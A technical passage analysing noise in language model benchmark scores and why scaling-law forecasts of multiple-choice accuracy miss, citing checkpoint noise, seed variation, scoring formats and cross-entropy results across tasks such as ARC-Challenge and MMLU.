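| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| MMLU, answer-text format | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| MMLU, answer-letter format | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| TriviaQA (short written answers) | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
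| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that the variation between initialisations is generally well below the 95% interval, but they compare one standard deviation with an interval that extends nearly two standard errors on each side. The standard deviation between initialisations is larger than one standard error on five of their 14 test versions, including TriviaQA and MMLU in the answer-letter format. It also includes some checkpoint noise, because each score comes from a single checkpoint.

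At the end of training, the ten models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.87 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.12 on HellaSwag. Bhagia and colleagues measured checkpoint noise of 0.40 and 0.16 points, respectively, on these tasks. The two teams used different models and data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that checkpoint noise can be less than half the variation between runs on some tasks.

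Newer measurements use fewer runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with different initialisations and data orders. Their average scores over a set of tasks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. The standard deviation across checkpoints for the same configuration was 0.5 points.

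An average over many tasks can hide larger changes on individual tasks. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model to 90% completion, then finished the training three times on different data. The average over ten tasks stayed between 55.5 and 55.7, while ARC-Easy ranged from 73.8 to 75.1 and CommonsenseQA from 63.1 to 64.8.

Scores may vary more between runs when developers fine-tune a finished model, or train it further on a narrower set of examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing the initialisation and data order of fine-tuning produced variation roughly twice as large as the error bar usually quoted for a benchmark. Noise measured in pretraining may therefore differ from the noise in a fine-tuned version of the target.

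### How many checkpoints to use

Five checkpoints give a rough estimate of a task's noise, and about 20 give an estimate within 20% of the true value for most benchmarks. Heineman and colleagues tested this on 30 late checkpoints of the 7B OLMo 2 model, saved 1,000 training steps apart. They treated the standard deviation over all 30 as the true noise, drew random subsets of 5, 10 and 20, and counted how often subsets of each size gave nearly the same value.

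With five checkpoints, the estimate was almost always less than twice the true noise, but on most tasks it was within 20% of the true noise only about 30% to 55% of the time. With 20 checkpoints, it was within 20% at least 95% of the time for 27 of the 36 tasks and task averages in the printed results, although the paper's text gives the count as 34 of 39. BoolQ was among the tasks below 95%, at 88%.

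The result for 20 checkpoints is somewhat optimistic because those 20 were among the 30 that defined the true noise. If checkpoint scores are independent and normally distributed, an estimate from 20 fresh checkpoints falls within 20% of the true noise about 78% of the time, and an estimate from five does so about 42% of the time. That is still accurate enough to tell a noisy task from a steady one, since the noise on BoolQ and MMLU differs by a factor of ten or more.

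MMLU's figure in this test was unusually low, at 54% even with 20 checkpoints, probably because of one stray checkpoint. With five checkpoints, the MMLU estimate stayed below twice the true noise in 83% of the draws, which is also the chance that five checkpoints drawn at random from the 30 leave out any particular one. The relative noise on MMLU was 2.3% for this model, compared with 1.0% for the smaller 1.5B model and 0.6% for the 13B. A plot of the 30 scores would show whether a single bad checkpoint had inflated the 2.3% figure.

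The standard deviation also overstates noise when a model is still improving, because it includes the steady rise in scores. Bhagia and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps in the shortest run of their 1.3B model, which lasted about 16,300 steps, so the last 20 checkpoints cover nearly a quarter of training. In the longest run, the last 20 cover about an eighth. If the scores are still rising, a forecaster can fit a straight line through them and measure the spread around the line.

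### Tests with generated answers

When a model writes out its answer, it usually picks each token partly at random, so its score varies even if the checkpoint and the questions stay the same. Miller splits the variance of a score into one part from the choice of questions and another from this sampling. Asking each question several times reduces only the sampling part. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

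On a small test, sampling alone can shift a score by several points. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports three evaluations of the same checkpoints on the 30 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points, even though each was an average over 32 answers per problem. With only one answer per problem, the standard deviation would be √32 (about 5.7) times larger, or roughly 4 to 7 points.

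The noise is also substantial for agents, models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The same system's score changed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove random choice. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their calculation that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

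Checkpoint noise is high on generated answers too, especially for small models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Heineman and colleagues measured relative noise of 15.3% for the 1.5B OLMo 2 model, 5.3% for the 7B and 2.4% for the 32B. Much of that fall is probably due to rising scores, since a low mean score makes relative noise larger. On BoolQ, relative noise also fell, from 2.4% for the smallest model to 0.6% for the largest. Noise measured on a small model can therefore overstate the noise around the target model's score.

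### Prompt and scoring set-up

The evaluator chooses the prompt and scoring set-up, so averaging over checkpoints or runs doesn't remove its effect. This effect does little harm to a forecast if the small models and the target model use the same set-up. If they use different ones, the resulting difference in scores becomes part of the forecast error. Switching between the two answer formats can change a score by far more than any of the noise described above.

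The set-up also changes how noisy the scores are, so a noise figure is valid only for the set-up in which it was measured. In the ten 7B models that Madaan and colleagues trained, the variation between initialisations on MMLU was 0.57 points with letters and 0.22 with answer text. They also measured how consistently scores rose during training, on a scale where 1 means they rose at every checkpoint. MMLU reached 0.95 with answer text but only 0.09 with letters, because the models were still scoring near chance in that format.

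### A procedure for one task

1. Measure the largest ladder model, as Bhagia and colleagues recommend, since it is the closest to the target. To judge a forecast after the target exists, measure the target's own late checkpoints as well.
2. Score at least 20 checkpoints from the end of the run, using the same prompt and answer format as the forecast. Five are enough for a first look. Plot them, check for stray points and remove any steady rise.
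3. Calculate the standard deviation and the relative noise for both task loss and accuracy. Calculate the standard error from the question set separately, and allow for questions that share a passage or template.
4. If the budget allows, repeat a small ladder run with other initialisations and data orders. Ten repeats of the smallest run would add less than 1% to the compute of Bhagia and colleagues' ladder, although a model that small may score too close to chance to be informative about accuracy.
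5. Record the model, the number of checkpoints and their spacing, the mean score, the noise in points and as a percentage, the number of questions, and the full prompt and scoring set-up. For generated answers, add the temperature and the number of answers per question.

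## Does noise explain the misses?

Bhagia and colleagues suggest that noise partly explains the misses. They recommend reporting the ladder's checkpoint noise beside each forecast, as a warning about which tasks may have large errors. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) similarly notes that accuracy on single tasks varies considerably between checkpoints, particularly in small models, and cites this as a reason to trust loss more than task scores.

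Noise sets a minimum for the error a forecaster should expect, but it seems too small to explain the two largest misses in the ladder study, which are more than ten times the noise.

### The correlation across ten tasks

To test the idea, Bhagia and colleagues restored BoolQ and Winogrande, which they had left out of the main forecasts, making ten tasks in all. They measured noise over the last ten checkpoints of the 1.3B model's longest run and compared it with the errors for the 7B target. The table covers seven of the tasks. The other three (CommonsenseQA, BoolQ and Winogrande) influence the result most, so they appear separately below.

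| Task | Loss noise (bits per byte) | Relative accuracy noise | Step 1 error | Step 2 error | Chained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.0047 | 2.51% | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.0045 | 0.61% | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0037 | 1.00% | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| MMLU | 0.0026 | 0.28% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Social IQa | 0.0024 | 0.61% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| PIQA | 0.0019 | 0.31% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
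| HellaSwag | 0.0007 | 0.25% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

All errors are relative. Step 1 error is the error in the predicted loss. Step 2 error is the error in the accuracy that the sigmoid predicts from the target's actual loss. Chained error is the error of the whole forecast.

Across the ten tasks, loss noise and step 2 error had a correlation (r) of 0.821 for the 7B target and 0.855 for the 13B. An r of 0 means no straight-line relation, and 1 means a perfect one. The p-values are 0.004 and 0.002, so correlations this strong would be rare if noise and error were unrelated. The 13B result adds little to the 7B result because both use the same noise figures and fitted curves.

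The correlation depends heavily on which tasks are included. The values in the rest of this subsection were recalculated from the printed table and do not appear in the paper. Over the seven tasks above, r is about 0.75. Adding CommonsenseQA and BoolQ lowers it to about 0.33, and then adding Winogrande raises it to 0.82. Winogrande must have both an unusually noisy loss and an unusually large step 2 error to change r that much.

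Winogrande is a poor task to rely on so heavily. The ladder's results on it did not improve steadily with scale, and the longest run scored only about 62%, where chance is 50%. Larger models can score well above that. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 69.2% for Meta's Llama 2 7B, 80.2% for its 70B version and 94% for humans. The ladder therefore covers only a small part of the curve, and a sigmoid fitted to that part could be badly wrong for a larger model even if every score were exact. Bhagia and colleagues list near-chance accuracy in small models as a separate cause of error.

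The correlation between loss noise and step 2 error also depends on the unit. The paper introduces relative noise to compare tasks, but its published correlation uses loss noise in bits per byte. With relative loss noise, the correlation drops to about 0.21.

A forecaster mostly cares about chained error, since nobody knows the target model's actual loss before training it. Chained error has a correlation of about 0.32 with loss noise and about 0.21 with relative accuracy noise. The second correlation is so low mainly because of BoolQ, which has the noisiest accuracy of the ten tasks, at 2.86%, but a chained error of only 1.8%.

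The claim looks better without BoolQ and Winogrande. Across the eight tasks in the main forecasts, accuracy noise and chained error have an r of about 0.59 and a rank correlation of about 0.84. The three tasks with the worst forecasts, OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets, are among the four noisiest. Adding BoolQ alone lowers r to 0.24.

Ten tasks are too few to tell us much about whether noise explains the misses. With ten points, r has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval around an r of 0.32 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, which includes both no relation and a strong one. The table also allows twelve pairings of a noise measure with an error for each target, and with so few tasks, some are likely to look strong by chance.

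### A larger test with 30 tasks

Heineman and colleagues repeated the comparison on 30 tasks, including mathematics and programming. They extended the ladder to 25 models and forecast the scores of the 13B OLMo 2 model. They measured noise as the relative standard deviation over the 13B model's last 30 checkpoints, saved 1,000 training steps apart. Noise and relative prediction error had a correlation of 0.653 (R² = 0.426), so differences in noise account for a little over two fifths of the variation in error between tasks.

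This is better evidence that noise and error go together. With 30 tasks, a correlation of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, although the tasks are not fully independent because five are versions of the same kind of school maths problem.

However, some of the relation between noise and error comes from dividing both by the task's score, which inflates both when the score is very low. The forecast missed GSM8K and a harder variant, GSM Symbolic P2, by the same 7.46 percentage points. The 13B model scored about 36% on GSM8K and about 4.5% on the variant, so the relative errors are 21% and 165%. The variant also has more than four times the relative noise, 16.5% against 3.7%, even though its score varied less in percentage points.

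Looking only at question-answering tasks avoids most of these very low scores. For 17 such tasks, recalculating from the printed results gives a correlation of about 0.3, both in relative terms and in percentage points. Those 17 exclude DROP, the reading test on which the forecast missed by 35 points. Including it raises the relative correlation to about 0.5, so here too a single task has a large effect.

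Heineman and colleagues measured noise on the target, which a developer can do only after training it, so their result can help explain a miss that has already happened. Bhagia and colleagues measured noise on a ladder model, which a developer can do before committing to the large run.

Ladder noise seems to be a reasonable substitute for target noise on these tasks. For nine of the ten tasks in the smaller study, relative accuracy noise in the 1.3B ladder model was within a factor of two of the noise that Heineman and colleagues measured in the 7B target. On OpenBookQA, both were about 2.5%. MMLU was the exception, at 0.28% for the ladder model and 2.3% for the target, but the target's figure probably includes one stray checkpoint.

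### Noise as a floor on the error

Suppose a forecaster exactly predicts the target's average score over many late checkpoints. The developer will probably take the score from one final checkpoint, which may be a little above or below that average. Even this ideal forecast will therefore miss, by about 0.8 standard deviations on average if the noise is normally distributed.

Real forecasts have other errors as well. If the sources of error are independent, the average squared error over many repetitions is:

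$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \sigma_F^2 + \sigma_T^2$$

Here b is the systematic error, σ_F is the random error in the forecast caused by noise in the small models' results, and σ_T is the noise in the target's score. Better curves can reduce b, and better measurements of the ladder can reduce σ_F, but neither changes σ_T. The typical error of any forecast of a single checkpoint therefore cannot fall below σ_T.

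A single forecast can have an error smaller than the noise by luck. In Heineman and colleagues' test, the relative error on Social IQa was 0.8%, less than the target's noise of 1.2%. Scoring the target a few thousand steps earlier could easily have produced a larger error, so this result is weak evidence that the method works well on Social IQa. On TriviaQA, the error was 2.9%, 14 times the noise of 0.2%, so it is very unlikely to be due to the choice of checkpoint.

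Heineman and colleagues reason that, for a scaling law with no bias, less noise in the target should mean a smaller error. But when the bias b is large, it can account for most of the error, and the noise is then a poor predictor of how far off the forecast will be.

Comparing each prediction error with the noise in the target model's score gives a rough idea of whether noise explains the miss. The table combines the errors Bhagia and colleagues reported for the 7B target with noise calculated from Heineman and colleagues' measurements of the same model. The noise figures are approximate because the two teams scored some tasks differently. On OpenBookQA, for example, the 13B model scored 48.6% in the first study and about 65% in the second.

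| Task | Forecast error (points) | Target's noise (points) | Error divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 0.4 | 7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 0.9 | 12 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 0.5 | 16 |

Noise could account for much of the error on MMLU, Social IQa and perhaps PIQA, where the forecasts were good, but not for the large misses on the ARC sets. On OpenBookQA, the noisiest of the eight tasks, the square of the noise is only about 6% of the squared error.

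MMLU's ratio would be about 2 if it were calculated with the relative noise of the 13B model, which shows no sign of a stray checkpoint. BoolQ is also close to the noise floor, with a chained error of 1.8% and target noise of 1.6%. Its good forecast may be partly luck, so it is a weaker counterexample to the claim about noisy tasks than it first appears. In Heineman and colleagues' forecasts for the 13B model, the error on BoolQ was 4.9%.

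### Where the ARC-Challenge error came from

The forecast for ARC-Challenge was 10.4 points too low, and neither checkpoint noise nor variation between training runs is large enough to explain the miss. Checkpoint noise was 0.4 points in the ladder model and about 0.9 in the target. The ten 7B models that Madaan and colleagues trained from different initialisations had a standard deviation of 0.87 points on this task. Adding that to the target's checkpoint noise would give a combined standard deviation of about 1.2 points, less than an eighth of the miss.

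Step 1 contributed about 5.7 points of the miss and step 2 about 4.7. Noise in the ladder could in principle have affected both.

The loss error was 7%, or about 0.05 bits per byte. The noise in the ladder model's loss was much smaller: 0.4%, or 0.0037 bits per byte. Bhagia and colleagues also averaged the last five checkpoints of each run before fitting, which would reduce the noise to about 0.2% if the checkpoints were independent.

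But extrapolation can magnify small errors. *Small-Scale Experiments* analyses how this happens in the simplest case, a power law with no floor. The fit is then a straight line on logarithmic axes, and errors in the small models' losses carry over directly to the prediction. For a line fitted to loss and compute across the ladder's 16 runs, the random error in the 7B prediction would be only about 1.1 times the error in each point. The formula that Bhagia and colleagues used has five constants and would magnify errors more. It would have to magnify them about 35 times to turn noise of 0.2% into an error of 7%.

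Some magnification is plausible, because researchers often cannot determine the constants precisely. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports refitting each scaling law 30 times, changing only the random starting points of the fitting program. When several sets of constants fitted the small models almost equally well, the program could settle on very different ones, and the predictions for held-out models then varied widely. The spread came from the fitting procedure, since the data had not changed.

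The printed constants for ARC-Challenge look unusual. In the step 1 formula, the exponent on model size is 0.79, compared with 0.23 for MMLU, so the size term falls to about 0.012 bits per byte at 7 billion parameters. Making the model infinitely large would therefore lower the predicted loss by only 0.012, but the actual loss was about 0.05 lower than predicted. The curve predicted almost no further gain from size, although it was fitted to just four model sizes, none larger than 1.3 billion parameters. A high exponent is not a reliable sign of a poor forecast, though. OpenBookQA's is 0.69, and the forecast of its loss was only 1.3% off.

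The choice of formula made a large difference. The compute-only version of step 1 used the same 16 runs, with the same noise, and had an error of just 2.4% on the ARC-Challenge loss. Noise may have contributed to the five-constant fit's error, but the simpler formula was much less vulnerable to it.

Heineman and colleagues made two sets of forecasts for the 13B target, one by fitting the curves to the ladder models' final checkpoints and the other by fitting them to averages over the last five. The error on ARC-Challenge was 8.44 points without averaging and 8.43 points with it, so checkpoint noise in the ladder had almost no effect on that miss.

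Averaging checkpoints does not remove variation between runs, so one unusually good or bad ladder run could still have skewed the curve. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) warns that developers can rarely tell from a single run whether its random seed was lucky. It also reports cases where adding a larger model made the predictions worse. It recommends training more models of different sizes, each with a different seed, rather than repeating one size. The published results do not rule out that an error of this kind contributed to the ARC-Challenge miss.

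Random noise is an even less likely explanation for the error in step 2. That fit used about 1,400 smoothed checkpoints, so fluctuations in individual scores largely cancelled out. The curve still predicted a score 4.7 points too low when given the target's actual loss. The longest ladder run scored about 40% on ARC-Challenge and the target scored 61.9%, so the forecast depended on the assumed shape of the curve between those scores.

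Most of the miss on ARC-Challenge appears to be systematic error, with the formula for the loss and the shape of the sigmoid each contributing roughly half. Bhagia and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty of predicting the task to high variance in both its loss and its accuracy. ARC-Challenge is noisier than most tasks, but the noise is too small to support that explanation.

### Whether C4 loss fixes the problem

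Replacing task loss with loss on C4, a web text dataset, cut the ARC-Challenge miss from 10.4 points to 0.9, or from 16.9% to 1.4% in relative terms. Both versions used the same accuracy scores for the ladder models and the target. If noise in those scores had caused the miss, changing which loss the forecast used would not have removed most of it.

The accurate ARC-Challenge forecast from C4 loss is good evidence against noise as the main cause, but it does not establish that C4 loss is the right feature for that task. Two offsetting errors could also have produced an accurate forecast. The fitted curve underestimated the 7B target's C4 loss by 2.0%, which raised every accuracy forecast. If step 2 predicted too low an accuracy for ARC-Challenge, as it did with task loss, the two errors would have partly cancelled.

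The 13B target gives mixed evidence. Forecasts from C4 loss missed by 2.5 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.7 points on ARC-Easy, compared with 11.1 and 10.0 points for forecasts from task loss. An improvement on two related tasks and two targets is unlikely to be pure coincidence, although the forecasts for both targets used the same curves.

However, the C4 forecasts were worse for the 13B model than for the 7B on all eight tasks. The underestimate of C4 loss grew from 2.0% to 3.8%, so the extrapolation got worse with distance. On OpenBookQA, the relative error rose from 2.0% to 10.4%, higher than the error with task loss. Bhagia and colleagues had already noted that the C4 curve fitted the ladder's OpenBookQA results poorly, with an average error of 2.35%, and took this as a sign that chance played a part in the good 7B forecast.

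They also caution that C4 loss may not predict accuracy on new tasks from other domains. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models with similar loss on general text can perform very differently on particular tasks. It proposes giving more weight to the tokens that matter for a capability, because a plain average weights all tokens equally.

A general loss can predict average accuracy across tasks well. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots mean accuracy on five tasks against validation loss, and models of different sizes and training strategies fall on a single curve. The five tasks include HellaSwag and OpenBookQA but not ARC-Challenge. An average can also stay close to the curve while one task drifts above it and another drifts below.

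Such drift is more likely over a long extrapolation. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fits curves to the first 80,000 steps of a single 7B training run and uses them to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps. Measures tailored to each task predicted accuracy better than general loss or compute did. The paper's explanation is that a general measure contains no information about the task, so its relation to accuracy is more likely to change during training. This supports using task-specific features in general, and it makes the poor performance of task loss on ARC-Challenge more puzzling.

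The choice of C4 is somewhat arbitrary. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that the relation between loss and task performance can change with the pretraining data, the task and the text used to measure loss, so another collection of web text might have given a different forecast for ARC-Challenge. C4 loss was clearly the better feature on that task for this ladder and data mix, but a forecaster with a different mix would need to check this again on models left out of the fit.

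### What noise can tell a forecaster in advance

Ladder noise sets an approximate minimum width for the error bar on a forecast of a single checkpoint. On OpenBookQA, relative noise of 2.51% at a forecast of 44.2% is about 1.1 points, so a range of two standard deviations either side of the forecast would be roughly 42% to 46.4%. That makes OpenBookQA the wrong task for choosing between two designs that differ by one point.

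The range is still too narrow to use as the whole error bar. The 7B target scored 49.4% on OpenBookQA, well outside it. On all eight tasks, including those with successful forecasts, the actual score was more than two standard deviations from the forecast. For MMLU, the range is only about 0.3 points either side, and the forecast missed by 0.6.

High noise is also a reason to inspect the ladder's results before fitting anything. BoolQ's accuracy was noisy and did not improve steadily with scale, although its forecast turned out well. Across the eight tasks in the main forecasts, noisier tasks tended to have larger errors, so a forecaster with limited time could reasonably check the noisiest tasks first.

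The amount of noise does not predict the size or direction of a systematic error. ARC-Easy and Social IQa had the same relative accuracy noise in the ladder, 0.61%, but their chained errors were 9.4% and 2.0%. The noise levels also gave no sign that the ARC forecasts would be too low or the CommonsenseQA forecast too high.

Low noise can be misleading for the same reason. CommonsenseQA had lower accuracy noise than Social IQa in the ladder, yet its loss forecast was off by 11.7%. In Heineman and colleagues' larger test, the 13B model's score on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points over its last 30 checkpoints, but the forecast was off by 7.7 points.

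## Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Multiple-choice accuracy can be hard to forecast even when noise is low, and the reason depends on the answer format. In the answer-text format, accuracy depends on the probabilities of both the right and wrong options, but task loss measures only the probability of the right one. In the answer-letter format, small models score about as well as guessing, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate.

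### From a probability to a right or wrong answer

Schaeffer and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, trace how a scorer turns a model's probabilities into a verdict on one question. The scorer starts with the log-likelihood of the correct answer and undoes the logarithm to get p, the probability of that text out of everything the model could have written. The scorer then ignores everything except the listed options and works out the correct answer's share of their combined probability:

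$$\text{share}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

The model gets the question right if the correct answer has the largest share.

The wrong options first affect the result when the scorer calculates the share. They can change the verdict from right to wrong even as the correct answer gains probability. The table shows how this happens, using the earlier question about the Earth's core and invented figures for three models of increasing size.

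| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "iron" (correct) | 2% | 6% | 30% |
| Probability of "magma" | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of "basalt" | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |
| Probability of "quartz" | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |
| Log-likelihood of "iron" | −3.9 | −2.8 | −1.2 |
| Share of "iron" | 50% | 30% | 68% |
| Verdict | Right | Wrong | Right |

The probability of "iron" triples between the small model and the medium one, and its log-likelihood improves at every step. But the probability of "magma" increases tenfold and overtakes that of "iron". This could happen if a model learns that the answer should be a substance from inside the Earth before it learns which one. A forecaster who predicted the probability of "iron" perfectly would still not know that the medium model gets the question wrong.

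If the correct option has more than 50% of the probability, the model answers correctly, because no other option can have more. On a four-option question, if the correct option has less than 25%, the model answers incorrectly, because at least one other option must have more. Between those values, whether the model is right depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options.

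Most scorers also adjust the log-likelihoods for answer length before comparing them. Gu and colleagues tried four rules on 15 models: no adjustment, dividing by the number of tokens, dividing by the number of characters, and comparing each answer's probability with its probability when the prompt leaves out the question. The last rule corrects for unusual wording, such as "Whirlpool bath", which is a less likely phrase than "Bathtub" whatever the question is.

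For ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, the OLMES standard compares each answer's probability after the question with its probability after an empty prompt. It divides the answer's log-probability by its length in characters for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and MMLU, and makes no adjustment for BoolQ and Winogrande. These choices scored within about a point of the best rule for each model, so the choice of rule matters little for comparing finished models. For a forecast, the small models and the target model should still be scored with the same rule. The empty-prompt comparison also makes the score depend on the answer's probability without the question, which changes as models grow.

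### How the link with compute weakens

Schaeffer and colleagues scored five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to find out where predictability is lost. They treated each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately. The families were Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. Some families consist of models of different sizes, and others consist of checkpoints from one model's training.

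For each question and each family, the researchers calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's score at every stage of the chain. A correlation near 1 means the score on that question rises steadily as compute increases.

On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Converting log-likelihood to probability did not change the correlations, because they are rank correlations and the conversion keeps the models in the same order. The proportion of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40% when the score was the correct answer's share of the total probability on the listed options. Converting these shares into right or wrong answers lowered the correlations further.

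The other benchmarks showed the same pattern. The stages came in the expected order, from most to least correlated with compute, in 82% to 90% of the comparisons, depending on the type of correlation.

The drop at the final stage is partly because right-or-wrong scores limit how high the rank correlation can be. Suppose a family has eight models and only the largest gets a question right. The score separates the largest model from the rest as cleanly as a right-or-wrong score can, but its rank correlation with compute is only 0.58. Questions that switch from wrong to right near either end of a family's range will therefore have correlations below 0.75, even if they switch only once. This doesn't affect the earlier drop from 90% to 40%, because shares can take any value between 0 and 1.

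The study also measures correlation across existing models, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that they did not test forecasts by setting aside the larger models and predicting their scores. Their results show that the wrong options weaken the relation between compute and the score on a question, but not how many points this adds to the error of a benchmark forecast.

A benchmark score averages results over hundreds or thousands of questions, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that changes on individual questions don't cancel out the way random measurement errors do. If probability moves from one wrong option, "basalt", to another, "magma", the model's answer may be marked differently, depending on how close the probability of "magma" already was to that of the correct option, "iron". The average probability of the wrong options is therefore not enough to calculate average accuracy.

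Average accuracy can still follow a smooth curve. Bhagia and colleagues forecast the 7B model's MMLU accuracy to within 0.6 points using only the loss on correct answers. Such a forecast works if the wrong options relate to the right one in roughly the same way in the target model as in the ladder models. The method doesn't check this, and on another task the relation may change beyond the ladder's range.

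### Why the Brier score doesn't help

Accuracy treats a narrow miss and a confident error alike, so a graded score might seem easier to forecast. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, is a common choice. It compares each option's share with the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_i (y_i - \text{share}_i)^2$$

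Here yᵢ is the ideal value for option i. A perfect answer scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

In the example above, the three models have Brier scores of 0.34, 0.76 and 0.16. The medium model is again worse than the small one, even though it gives "iron" three times the probability. The Brier score removes the abrupt switch between right and wrong, but it is calculated from the shares, which depend on how much probability the model gives the wrong options.

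Schaeffer and colleagues found the same thing in real models, where Brier scores correlated more closely with compute than accuracy did, but no more closely than the probability shares they are calculated from. A graded score like this can remove sudden jumps caused by the right-or-wrong cut-off, but it cannot recover the correct answer's probability before it was restricted to the listed options, which was the quantity that followed compute well.

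### How the wrong options change with scale

Larger models usually give more probability to both the correct answer and the wrong options, a pattern Schaeffer and colleagues found on several benchmarks as compute increased. This makes sense for well-written tests, because a model that learns what plausible answers look like will also give more probability to the plausible wrong ones.

The probability of the correct answer is too loosely related to the probability of the wrong options to be of much use in a forecast. For any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude between questions and models. A model can therefore give the correct answer a 5% probability on two questions and get one right and the other wrong.

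Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate scaling curve to each wrong option on each question. A forecaster could then predict the model size at which the correct answer becomes more probable than any wrong one. For MMLU, this would mean fitting about 56,000 curves, one for each of the four options on 14,042 questions, using only a small number of models. Averaging the options first would require far fewer curves but would hide which wrong option was most probable. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether anyone can fit the individual curves well enough to extrapolate them, and the wide spread in their data is a reason to doubt it.

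### Adding the wrong options to the loss

Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, keeping their two-step method but replacing task loss with a loss that includes every option. They call it task cross-entropy. For one question it is:

$$\text{CE} = L_{\text{correct}} + \ln\sum_k e^{-L_k}$$

Here Lₖ is the loss per byte on option k, and the benchmark's value is the average over all questions. Cross-entropy falls when the correct answer becomes more likely or when a wrong option becomes less likely. If a model assigns all the options equal probability, cross-entropy equals the logarithm of the number of options, which is 0.69 for two options and 1.39 for four.

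Step 2, the conversion from loss to accuracy, was more accurate with the new loss. Given the target models' actual cross-entropy, its average relative error was 2.75%, compared with 3.6% for task loss. The fit was particularly good on ARC-Challenge, where task loss had left the 7B prediction 4.7 points too low. This suggests that some of that error arose because task loss ignores the wrong options. However, the researchers also changed the shape of the step 2 curve, so the new loss may not account for all of the improvement.

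The complete forecast got worse on average. The table gives the absolute errors in percentage points.

| Task | 7B, task loss | 7B, cross-entropy | 13B, task loss | 13B, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 8.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 13.1 | 11.1 | 12.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
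| Social IQa | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | 3.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

Cross-entropy gave better forecasts on four tasks and worse ones on the other four. The largest change was on MMLU, where the relative error for the 7B model rose from 1.3% to 18.3%.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because cross-entropy has a very narrow range. On PIQA, a model that is guessing has a cross-entropy of 0.69, and a model with a cross-entropy of 0.65 has 83% accuracy. Over that range, an error of 0.01 in cross-entropy therefore changes the predicted accuracy by about 8 points on average.

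The range is narrow because the formula uses loss per byte. If the correct PIQA answer has a loss only 0.09 per byte lower than the wrong one, cross-entropy is already down to 0.65. Over a 50-character answer, this difference makes the correct answer more than 20 times as likely as the wrong one. A model can therefore strongly prefer the correct answer while its cross-entropy stays close to the value for guessing.

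Small percentage errors in step 1 are misleading for the same reason. The step 1 prediction of the 13B model's cross-entropy on PIQA was off by 0.6%, or about 0.004. But that is a tenth of the difference in cross-entropy between guessing and 83% accuracy, and the final accuracy forecast was off by 2.4 points.

The step 1 curve also exaggerated the benefit of extra training data. At both 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, it underestimated the performance of the ladder models trained on the least data and overestimated that of the models trained on the most. This kind of error may grow in extrapolation, because the target models had far more training data than any ladder model.

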